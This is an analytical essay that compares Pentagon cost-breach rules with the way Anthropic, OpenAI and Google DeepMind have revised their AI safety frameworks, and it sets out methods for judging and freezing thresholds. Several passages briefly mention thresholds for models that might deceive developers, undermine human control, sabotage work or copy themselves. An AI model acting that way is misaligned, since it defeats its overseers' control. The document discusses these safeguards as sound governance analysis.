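The Air Force's Sentinel programme is a recent case of a very large overrun under the rule. Sentinel entered full development in September 2020 and had a critical breach in January 2024, when it was on course to cost about $160 billion, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). In July 2024 William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, put the expected cost at $140.9 billion. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that this was 81 percent over the earlier estimate, implying an earlier estimate of about $78 billion.

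The main problem was the infrastructure rather than the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman III's silos and other infrastructure, but then found much of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. This was the kind of error in a first estimate that McNicol found most costly. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) also describes unresolved problems with design tools and performance requirements, an unfinished design for the launch facility, and software behind schedule.

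LaPlante certified the programme as essential, withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to build 450 new silos. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that as many as 120 of them may need land the Air Force does not own. The Air Force has begun a new environmental analysis to supplement the one it finished in 2023.

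In February 2026 a programme official told reporters that Sentinel was on track to regain its approval by the end of the year, but could not say how much it would cost, according to Defense One (2026). GAO said that month that the programme would cost "at least $141 billion" and called the true figure uncertain. New cost figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, so more than two and a half years after the breach, Congress still lacked the figures it is supposed to use to judge the programme.

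The schedule is also uncertain. An official quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) was aiming for a first launch in 2027, while GAO puts it in March 2028, about four years later than first planned. The Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than it intended.

The rule forced the department to find out what had gone wrong and to defend the programme in public. It is less clear whether the rule saved money. The gap between $160 billion and $141 billion could reflect real savings or just a different estimate, and the decision to replace every silo came later.

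The new baseline will determine how much Sentinel's cost can grow before another breach. If the department reset both the original and current baselines to $141 billion, and the number of missiles stayed the same, Sentinel would not reach another significant breach until it cost about $162 billion, more than twice the first estimate.

### Ways round the limits

A programme can sometimes avoid a breach by ordering fewer units. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and that the programme's manager said the aim was "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". A smaller order normally raises unit cost, so this can work only if the cancelled units would have cost more than the rest.

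More often, programmes use a change in the order to excuse a breach. The department said the DDG-1000 destroyer breached because the Navy cut its order from ten ships to three, not because of poor performance. The later root-cause analysis found that the ship also depended on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start. The Apache Block III helicopter programme blamed its breach on the addition of 56 new aircraft to an upgrade of old ones, but independent estimates showed that it would have had a critical breach even without them.

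Some order changes have legitimate reasons. The Army cut its purchase of Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it thought it needed fewer, and unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent while total cost fell by 36 percent. GAO suggested tracking development costs separately, since the size of the order does not affect them. When it applied the breach limits to those costs alone, 13 programmes that had never breached would have breached, nine of them critically.

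A breach rule can miss cost growth when it tests several large items together. The record has a clearer example of this than of managers splitting a programme into pieces too small for the rule to cover. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by 22.9 and 24.0 percent since the 2008 budget. Neither ship caused a breach, because the test applied to the whole class. Each carrier cost more than most entire programmes, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might want to test each ship on its own.

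A programme can also fall outside the system. The Missile Defense Agency did not report Nunn-McCurdy breaches when GAO wrote in 2011. More recently, the department has moved large projects onto the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route meant to deliver within five years. The breach rules do not apply to it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found 23 of these projects, with planned spending of at least $49 billion. Speed is a legitimate reason to use the route, and nobody has shown that officials chose it to avoid the breach rules, but its use may explain some of the recent fall in breaches.

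Restructuring after a critical breach can also return measured growth to zero, as it may for Sentinel.

Programmes can also hide delays. GAO found in 2026 that several had postponed intermediate milestones without changing their final delivery dates, so it doubted that those dates were realistic. Someone who looked only at the promised delivery date would see no slippage until very late. The act also doesn't count the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A manager can therefore stay within the limits by choosing a design that is cheaper to buy but costs more to run.

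The evidence mostly points to first estimates that were too low, even though padding them would have been the simplest way to avoid a breach. GAO reported in 2008 that departments often underestimated development costs, in some cases by 30 to 40 percent. The Army's first estimate for one battlefield communications network was too low by at least $1.3 billion, partly because the Army had assumed that commercial radios would be adequate. Programmes have to compete for money before they begin, and a low estimate helps them win it. Managers have little reason to ask for more to prevent a breach that would come years later, probably under someone else.

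### Civilian versions

Lawmakers have copied the act elsewhere. A 2010 law set cost-growth limits of 15 and 25 percent for major intelligence programmes. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have required the Department of Homeland Security to notify Congress when a programme's costs grew by 15 or 20 percent, or when it was delayed by 180 or 365 days.

NASA's rule has a stricter default than the one for weapons programmes. The agency must notify Congress when a major project's development cost grows by 15 percent or a milestone slips by six months. Once growth passes 30 percent, NASA must stop spending on the project after 18 months unless Congress passes a law to continue it. A weapons programme can continue after a critical breach if the Secretary of Defense certifies it, whereas a NASA project needs approval from outside the agency, although Congress can give that approval as readily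 as the Secretary can certify a programme.

Federal computer projects show how common resets become when agencies control them. In a 2008 review, GAO estimated from a survey of 24 agencies that 48 percent of major information technology projects had been rebaselined. Of those, 51 percent had been rebaselined at least twice and about 11 percent four times or more. The agencies gave reasons such as changes in goals and funding, and many of the resets were no doubt justified. All 24 agencies had policies on rebaselining, but GAO found that none of the policies were complete.

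### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Weapons costs are measured in dollars, yet it took decades of argument over inflation, order size and added capabilities to settle what counted as growth. "Meaningful assistance" to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon has no unit, so nobody can say that a company's threshold has moved by 30 percent. An AI framework therefore cannot simply borrow the two percentages.

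Congress also pays for the weapons. The department knows that Congress can refuse next year's money, so even a weak notification has some force. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who may welcome news that a model has become more capable. A regulator can fine a company for breaking its framework, but that threat is slower and less certain than a refusal of funding.

A weapon also has an outside customer. The Air Force needs the Sentinel missile to work and complains when it is late, and Congress complains about the cost. When an AI company weakens a safeguard, its customers may get a better product sooner and so have little reason to complain, and the people who would be harmed by an attack have no contract with the company.

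The incentives for setting the first baseline also differ. A weapons programme gains from a low cost estimate, but its actual spending eventually shows that the estimate was too low. An AI company gains from a threshold so high or so vague that no model clearly crosses it, and that flaw may never come to light. If testers miss a dangerous ability and nobody misuses it, the company's record will look the same as that of a company whose model was safe.

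## Judging a company's revision: correction or slippage

Anyone judging a revised safety framework must rely on the successive texts, their dates and the company's stated reasons, because there is no figure like unit cost to compare. An outsider can usually tell from these what changed and by how much, but the motive is much harder to establish.

### Five steps

The order of the steps matters. A company's explanation tends to colour everything a person reads after it, so it should come late.

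1. Collect every version, including the minor ones, and put the same passage from each side by side.
2. For each change, write down which part of the commitment moved (the threshold, the test, the safeguard, the deadline or the decision-maker) and whether it became stricter, looser or just different.
3. Check the calendar for a product launch, a missed obligation or a model close to the threshold.
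4. Read the company's reason against the older text. Ask whether the company learned something after writing that text, and whether the lesson accounts for the whole change.
5. Compare the newest wording with the first version, skipping everything in between.

A revision looks like a correction if the company can name a lesson that explains all of it. It looks like slippage if the new wording excuses a failure to keep the old promise, appears just before that promise would have become hard to keep, or is justified by something the company already knew when it made the promise. Many revisions are a mix of the two, so it helps to judge each change separately.

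### Three days late, three months longer

Anthropic has the fullest record of revisions on which to practise this judgement. Its policy page, as updated on 2 December 2026, listed nine versions, the newest being version 3.4 from July. The first version sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4.

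In that version, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that counts better methods as well as more hardware. The October 2024 revision extended the interval from three months to six, after the round of tests that finished three days late.

Anthropic's complaint about rushed testing is believable, since the same review found tests that lacked basic techniques. But the three-month check was meant to catch improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and new tools, which keep accumulating during testing. The 2023 text also expected that more dangerous models might need more frequent testing. A short grace period would have covered a three-day delay.

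The same revision removed something more important, the safety margin between tests. Under the first policy, Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level, and it would test at every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It said that current techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind, and it replaced the margin with informal estimates.

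Anthropic was probably right to drop the numerical margin, since a margin that nobody can measure gives little protection. But it kept the fourfold testing interval, and the margin had been the reason to think that interval was short enough.

Version 3.4 has no fixed testing interval. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and another within 30 days of deciding that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The public gets a fuller account of the risks than it did in 2023, and the company has more freedom over when to test.

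### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to write its rules one level ahead, rather than for models several generations away. Before first training an ASL-3 model, it would define the abilities that called for ASL-4 and the tests that would warn of them. Anthropic explained that it would then always have guardrails for its next model. The promise also meant that the company would write each rule before it had a model that the rule could restrict.

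In October 2024 Anthropic was still working on the thresholds for ASL-4. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and withdrew the promise. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

In the changelog, Anthropic explains the change by saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a fair reason to stop grouping them, since a model might approach the threshold for automating research long before the one for weapons, or the other way round, but it doesn't explain the change in timing. Anthropic could have kept the timing by promising, for each danger separately, to define the next threshold's tests before any model reached the current one. Instead, in version 2.2, it promised to specify the safeguards for a threshold, at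 the latest, before training or deploying a model that reached it, which moved the deadline back by a whole level.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the launch, accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered warning tests, which the policy did not contain. Both statements were accurate, so Anthropic had kept about half of the promise.

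The spokesperson also objected to the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time, pointing out that the board has to approve each amendment. Board approval constrains a careless executive, but it is less reassuring to outsiders, who want to know whether the board gave up something they were relying on.

Anthropic disclosed the change, but it was easy to miss. On its updates page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but not the promise this commitment replaced. It recorded the replacement in the changelog at the back of the policy and, according to a later amendment to Obsolete's article, in a redline linked from the updates page.

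### The insider exclusion

The May 2025 amendment on insiders took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4 launched. Anthropic's stated reason for the change needs checking against both the amended footnote and the older policy.

In the main text of version 2.2, Anthropic still lists "internal employees" among the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop. A footnote limits this to employees without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated insider" and is out of scope. The definition depends on a person's permissions, so an engineer of ordinary skill could qualify. Anthropic did not publish how many employees this exclusion covers.

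The number matters because the standard still has to stop criminal hackers, and outsiders often get in by taking over an employee's account. If the company does not protect the weights against a privileged engineer, it may also struggle to protect them against a criminal who has stolen that engineer's credentials.

Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a likelier route than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. In its 2023 policy, the company had treated theft more seriously. It wrote that a malicious actor with a stolen ASL-3 model would pose "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse", and its measures for storing such models were mainly about security. The two positions are compatible, since theft can be dangerous and still be the less likely route. But the 2025 changelog cites no new evidence about theft, so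 it is unclear what the company had learned.

The older text also supports Anthropic's case. In its sketch of ASL-4, the 2023 policy aimed to make theft prohibitively costly for a state even with help from a significant number of employees. This suggests that the company had always expected to deal with the most dangerous insiders at the next level up. Before the amendment, though, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

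Anthropic's notice called the amendment "a minor revision". The amendment's timing raises the question of whether the company could have met the older standard on launch day. It may have. The policy also allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and a company that examines a standard closely just before applying it will sometimes find a real mistake. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating whether its security met the previous wording on 13 May. Without such a statement, an outsider should record that the safeguard was loosened, that the reason given is plausible but incomplete, and that the question of compliance is unresolved.

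### The pause commitment

The largest change came in version 3.0, in February 2026. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic had committed, in bold type, to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their deployment whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's call for such policies, described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said that the company was adopting its protocols unilaterally.

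Version 3.0 divided the policy in two. One part sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections. The other describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, which Anthropic recommends but does not promise to do alone. Version 3.0 put protection against theft by a state's best hackers in the second part and dropped the general promise to pause.

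Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly on safety, and some of the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for later levels might be impossible for a single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

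The main argument is that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Some of Anthropic's revision reflects experience it lacked in 2023, when nobody had spent two years trying to decide whether a model had crossed a biological threshold. The competitive argument is older. In its first policy, Anthropic already warned of a "race to the bottom" and refused to treat the dangers of other companies' models as an excuse for its own. It also foresaw that a pause would be expensive and committed to managing its finances accordingly. Anthropic has since changed its estimate of how governments and rivals would behave, and the new estimate may well be more accurate, but it is also much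 more convenient for the company.

The most useful outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published on the Centre's blog as their own view. They first reacted rather negatively to the revision and became more positive after closer study, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it strongly signals that the danger is serious. They expect much less effect when a company reports a high risk and defends deployment anyway.

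Williams and Freund also record the complaint that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. Another worry is that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. They argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has.

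On the other side, Williams and Freund compare three options the company had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise but used an exception to escape it, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. The third option, which they think was best, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason never to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have imposed enormous burdens on it.

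That case is reasonable, but it leaves out a narrower promise. Anthropic could have kept the pledge for the levels it could reach alone and dropped it for the rest. Williams and Freund come close to this when they suggest more unilateral commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability.

Two of their reassurances look weaker when compared with the first version. One is that the commitment had always been conditional, because of an escape clause about competitors. But their own footnote explains that the 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency and that Anthropic broadened it in 2024. The changelog for that revision does not mention the broadening. The other is that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards in February 2026. This is true when measured from version 2.2, but that version had already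 excluded the insiders, so measuring from an earlier version does show a loss.

The timing of a revision also matters, and Anthropic removed one obligation when it was close to taking effect. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold and moved the nearest equivalent of that duty into the recommendations for industry. Anthropic had not been avoiding the subject, since it published a report on the model's sabotage risk on the same day as the announcement.

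### Changes that no notice mentions

Comparing the first version with the latest also reveals changes that the changelog does not record. The clearest of these changes concerns cyberattacks. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to have experts try to extract dangerous help from an ASL-3 model before deploying it, and cybersecurity was one of the subjects they had to cover. The 2024 policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation, but set no threshold or required safeguards for it, and Version 3.0 dropped the subject.

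Williams and Freund noticed that last step and correctly observed that cyber operations had not been a formal category in the previous version. Comparison with that version shows the loss of a plan to investigate, while comparison with the original shows the loss of a condition for deployment. The subject was still important six months after version 3.0, when OpenAI placed its Astra model at its highest level for cyber capability.

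Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text and guessed that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. That may be the reason, and it may be a good one, but a company that wants credit for a correction still has to say what it corrected.

Anthropic also weakened its commitment to prepare for a pause. In the first version of its policy, it promised to "manage our plans and finances" so that it could afford to stop training. By version 2.2, it promised only to write and rehearse internal procedures for pausing and to tell people inside the company that pauses might happen. The changelog doesn't record the removal of the financial promise. It should, because a company that has arranged its finances around uninterrupted growth will find even a firmly worded promise to pause very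 hard to keep.

Comparing a revision with older policies, and not just the previous version, sometimes helps the company. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. This is a cut from the previous version. But under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised most staff only summaries of the equivalent reports, and under the 2023 policy it had promised test results to the board and trustees, with no similar provision for staff. On this point, Anthropic now promises more openness than it originally did.

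### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored High or lower.

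OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI explained that they had played no practical part in its safety work because its strict requirements began at High. This is largely right about the safeguards, but outsiders can no longer see a model approaching a threshold as its rating rises from Low to Medium. The headline finding is now whether the model has reached High.

OpenAI also changed its deployment rule. It had required a model's score after safeguards to fall to a named level, and now requires the safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Both versions depend on the company's judgement, but the first committed it to a published rating that others could dispute.

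OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which now covers only dangers that meet certain criteria, including that the harm is severe, measurable, and either immediate or irreversible. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The choice is defensible because influence on public opinion is usually gradual and difficult to attribute to a single model, but OpenAI knew in 2023 that persuasion was gradual and difficult to measure, and included it anyway. It had since used the category to rate several models Medium, including GPT-4o and o1, though none of its persuasion ratings would have blocked a release.

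OpenAI published the new framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day, along with the first safety report written under the new rules. There is no sign that o3 would have failed the old rules. But because the gap was so short, nobody outside the company could discuss the revised rules before OpenAI first used them.

OpenAI announced both of these removals and gave its reasons. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that it had not listed another change: OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models as broadly as before. Fine-tuning is extra training on selected material, and it can bring out abilities that the standard version does not show. Such a change weakens the test without changing any threshold.

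### Google DeepMind's three versions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Some of the changes made the framework stricter, and others made it weaker.

The safeguards became more definite. The first version described several security levels without assigning them to thresholds, and the second recommended one for each threshold. The third extended the company's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

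The list of dangers changed as well. The first version had a threshold for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. The second version dropped this threshold and introduced an approach to models that might deceive their developers, with thresholds for the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. The new approach covers some of the same danger, but a model could conceivably reach the old threshold without reaching the new ones. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had done the opposite with a similar danger five months earlier, when it dropped its persuasion category.

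The testing schedule became vaguer. In 2024 the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the second version it said it would test its most powerful models regularly. The announcement of that version presented the stronger security recommendations, a more consistent procedure for safeguards and the work on deception as the main changes, and did not mention the schedule. The original schedule was only an aim, so the company did not break a promise by dropping it. But without a stated interval, readers can no longer check whether a test is overdue.

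### How openly the companies recorded each change

The changes fall into four groups according to how the company disclosed them.

| Disclosure | Changes |
|---|---|
| Announced with a reason | Anthropic's longer testing interval, its abandoned sixfold margin and its withdrawn pause commitment; OpenAI's removal of the lower levels and persuasion |
| Announced but understated | Anthropic's insider exclusion |
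| Recorded in a changelog or redline but missing from the public notice | Anthropic's dropped promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance |
| Visible only by comparing the texts | Anthropic's changes on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and finances for a pause; Google DeepMind's vaguer testing schedule |

Calling a change "minor" means fewer people will read it, because journalists and researchers have limited time and most will not open a redline to check a minor edit. Anthropic may have thought the insider amendment was minor, but a company is badly placed to judge how much a change matters to people who rely on the commitment. A neutral notice would have said that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

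A full disclosure can also start from too recent a point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section with headings for five policy changes since the previous Risk Report. This helps readers of the previous report, but it doesn't help anyone find out what has happened since 2023.

Anthropic keeps an original baseline for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that it does not treat as binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the archive gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. Anyone can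 compare the result with the original goal. It would help if Anthropic kept the same kind of record for its firmer commitments.

### Open retreats

The most consequential change in the table is in the first row, where Anthropic ended its pause commitment. The company announced the change, explained it at length and left the old versions online. Better disclosure might have added a marked-up comparison of the versions, but it would not have saved the commitment, because the board could approve the change and nobody outside the company could block it.

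Making the change openly still had some value. Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, and that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The promise to pause would then have lost its force without any change in wording, and outsiders might have gone on relying on it for years. After an open retreat, governments and rivals at least know that they can no longer count on the company to stop.

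Critics can also be too harsh about the retreat. By Anthropic's own account, no model had required a pause before it withdrew the promise, so there is no proven slippage. But the cumulative drift is large. In 2023 the company's default was to stop unless its safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund describe the new default as a lower level of protection, which Anthropic will raise if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

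Nine months later the company paused anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the decision in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

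Anthropic's decision to hold back new models from general release counts in its favour, because critics of version 3.0 feared that a company without a promise to pause would never hold anything back. But version 3.4, which was still in force two days after the announcement, permits such a pause but doesn't require it, except in a few situations that depend on what competitors are doing. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could have checked a decision to resume against the written condition that the safeguards for the relevant level were in place. The current policy has no general condition of that kind, so if Anthropic resumes releases next month, outsiders will have little basis in the policy for judging whether it resumed too early.

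## Writing a threshold that stays comparable with its original

Comparing a revised threshold with its original works only if the company recorded the original in full. If it recorded only the sentence describing the dangerous ability, it can later change the test, the testing effort or the safeguard, and outsiders will have nothing to compare the change with.

### What to freeze on the first day

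A frozen record is a file that states the whole commitment as the company first approved it and that nobody edits afterwards. It needs the threshold's wording, its purpose, the test and scoring rule, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, the required safeguard, and the dates. The company can still change its current policy as often as it likes.

Stating a threshold's purpose helps readers judge later edits. In February 2026 Anthropic justified its threshold for automated AI research partly on the grounds that such automation could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. Its July decision not to count steady progress as a crossing looks reasonable given that purpose, since a constant pace does not bring the other threats forward. Without a stated purpose, a reader could say only that the threshold had become harder to reach.

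The record needs to include the test itself because companies replace tests without amending their policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy. The company later used different tasks, which it considered a stronger assessment, and in 2024 it acknowledged that its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. If the record included the placeholder tasks, anyone with access to the model could run both sets of tasks and see whether the new set was easier to pass.

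Changing the scoring rule can matter as much as changing the questions. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates a task's length by averaging the times of successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Suppose a company promised to act at 40 hours and its model measured 30. If failed attempts were taken into account, the same model with the same answers would measure between 38 and 44 hours.

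A written threshold can easily leave out how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic's first policy gave a figure of 1 percent of compute for this, and in October 2024 the company replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort expected of an adversary. The newer standard is closer to what matters, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether testers are putting in more or less effort than before. A frozen record should give the computing budget, staff hours, tools, and whether testers used a version of the model that rarely refuses.

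The record should state the result the safeguard must achieve and list the controls in place on the first day. It also needs the date the company approved the commitment and the deadline for the safeguard. The deadline may be an event, such as the first external deployment.

### Proving that nobody altered the record

A dated public archive is the simplest proof of a threshold's original wording. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, but in the policy it promises only to keep the current version on its website. It does promise to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company could therefore take down its 2023 policy without breaking a written commitment, so a library, regulator or web archive that it does not control should also hold copies.

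A cryptographic hash lets anyone with a copy of the file check whether it has changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The company puts the whole record in one file, computes its hash and publishes the hash somewhere it cannot edit later, such as a newspaper notice or a regulator's register. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash years later, and if it matches the published one, the file is the same as it was on the day of publication.

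Outsiders can do this too. AI for Less Suffering, a small website, stored a hash of a page about Anthropic's policy on 19 April 2026. It is better to hash the policy document itself, because a web page's hash changes when its layout does, even if the promises stay the same. A hash is also useless unless somebody keeps the file.

Hashes are most useful for material that the company cannot publish, such as test questions about biological weapons. It can publish the hash now and show the questions to a reviewer later. If the secret is short, such as a passing score of 20, anyone could hash every number up to 100 and find the match, so the company should first add a long random string to the file.

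The same method would suit redacted reports. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A published hash of the full text would let future readers of that text confirm that it had not changed since November 2026.

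A hash does not show that the company kept its promise or that the file was the only one. A company could secretly prepare three thresholds, hash them all and later reveal the most convenient one, so it has to announce at the start which hash belongs to which commitment.

### Numbers and descriptions

A numerical threshold, such as a score of 20 on a named test, is easy to compare with its successor, but the test may measure the wrong thing and will eventually become outdated. A descriptive threshold, such as meaningful help to a novice, tracks the danger more closely and outlasts any one test, but two honest readers can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

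The same number can also mean different things under different measures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times those from OpenAI's internal measure and 41 times those from Google's. A promise to act once models could do "a week's work" would take effect at very different times under these measures.

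It is better to write a threshold as both a description and a number. The description is the rule, and crossing the number obliges the company to explain itself. If a model crosses the number but the company believes the model has not met the description, the company can say so and give its reasons, which others can check against both original statements.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

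The number in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress, has hardly changed, but the wording around it has.

Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration in scaling. Version 2.2 of the policy still included an estimate that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024. Doubling that rate means fitting two years' growth into one, which squares the annual multiple, so crossing the higher level meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' growth in one but dropped the estimate. Version 3.1 added an example in which ninefold growth becomes 81-fold, but the ninefold figure is only an illustration.

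The table follows the wording from version 3.0 onwards. "Looser" means that more has to happen before the threshold is met.

| Part | 3.0, February 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two years of progress in one | Double the rate | Unchanged | None |
| Compared with | Pace of 2018–2024 | Pace expected without significant AI help | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace seen without such help | Unclear in 3.1, looser in 3.4 |
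| What must speed up | "AI progress" | Aggregate AI capabilities | Unchanged | Clarifies, but rules out an easier reading |
| Evidence | A model could do it | Anthropic observes or expects it | Unchanged | Mostly tighter |
| Cause | The model | Plausibly, in large part, automation | Unchanged | Clarifies |
| Further acceleration | Not mentioned | The trend "could" lead to it | The trend "seems likely" to lead to it | Looser both times |
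| Alternative route | None | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Unchanged | Tighter on paper |

The alternative route probably matters little, because models able to replace every researcher would almost certainly double the pace as well.

The change in the comparison matters most. Suppose capabilities rose by 10 points a year on some index between 2018 and 2024, the fastest sustained stretch without AI help was 15 points a year, and Anthropic would now expect 12 without such help. The threshold would be 20 points a year under version 3.0 (February), 24 under version 3.1, and 30 under version 3.4 (July), which is 50 percent looser than in February. If Anthropic instead expected 8 points without AI help, version 3.1's threshold would be 16, tighter than version 3.0's, but version 3.4's would still be 30. The fastest sustained stretch can hardly be slower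 than the average for the period, so the July threshold is almost certainly no lower than February's.

The July edit did restore an observable baseline, since a past pace leaves records, while nobody can measure how fast AI would have advanced without AI. Anthropic defines a sustained pace as one lasting at least three model generations. Freezing the figure for that pace too, along with the data behind it, would help.

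The wording on evidence has already had consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The April edit made the policy more cautious on this point, because Version 3.0's threshold depended on what "a model could" do, and the same evidence might not have been enough in February.

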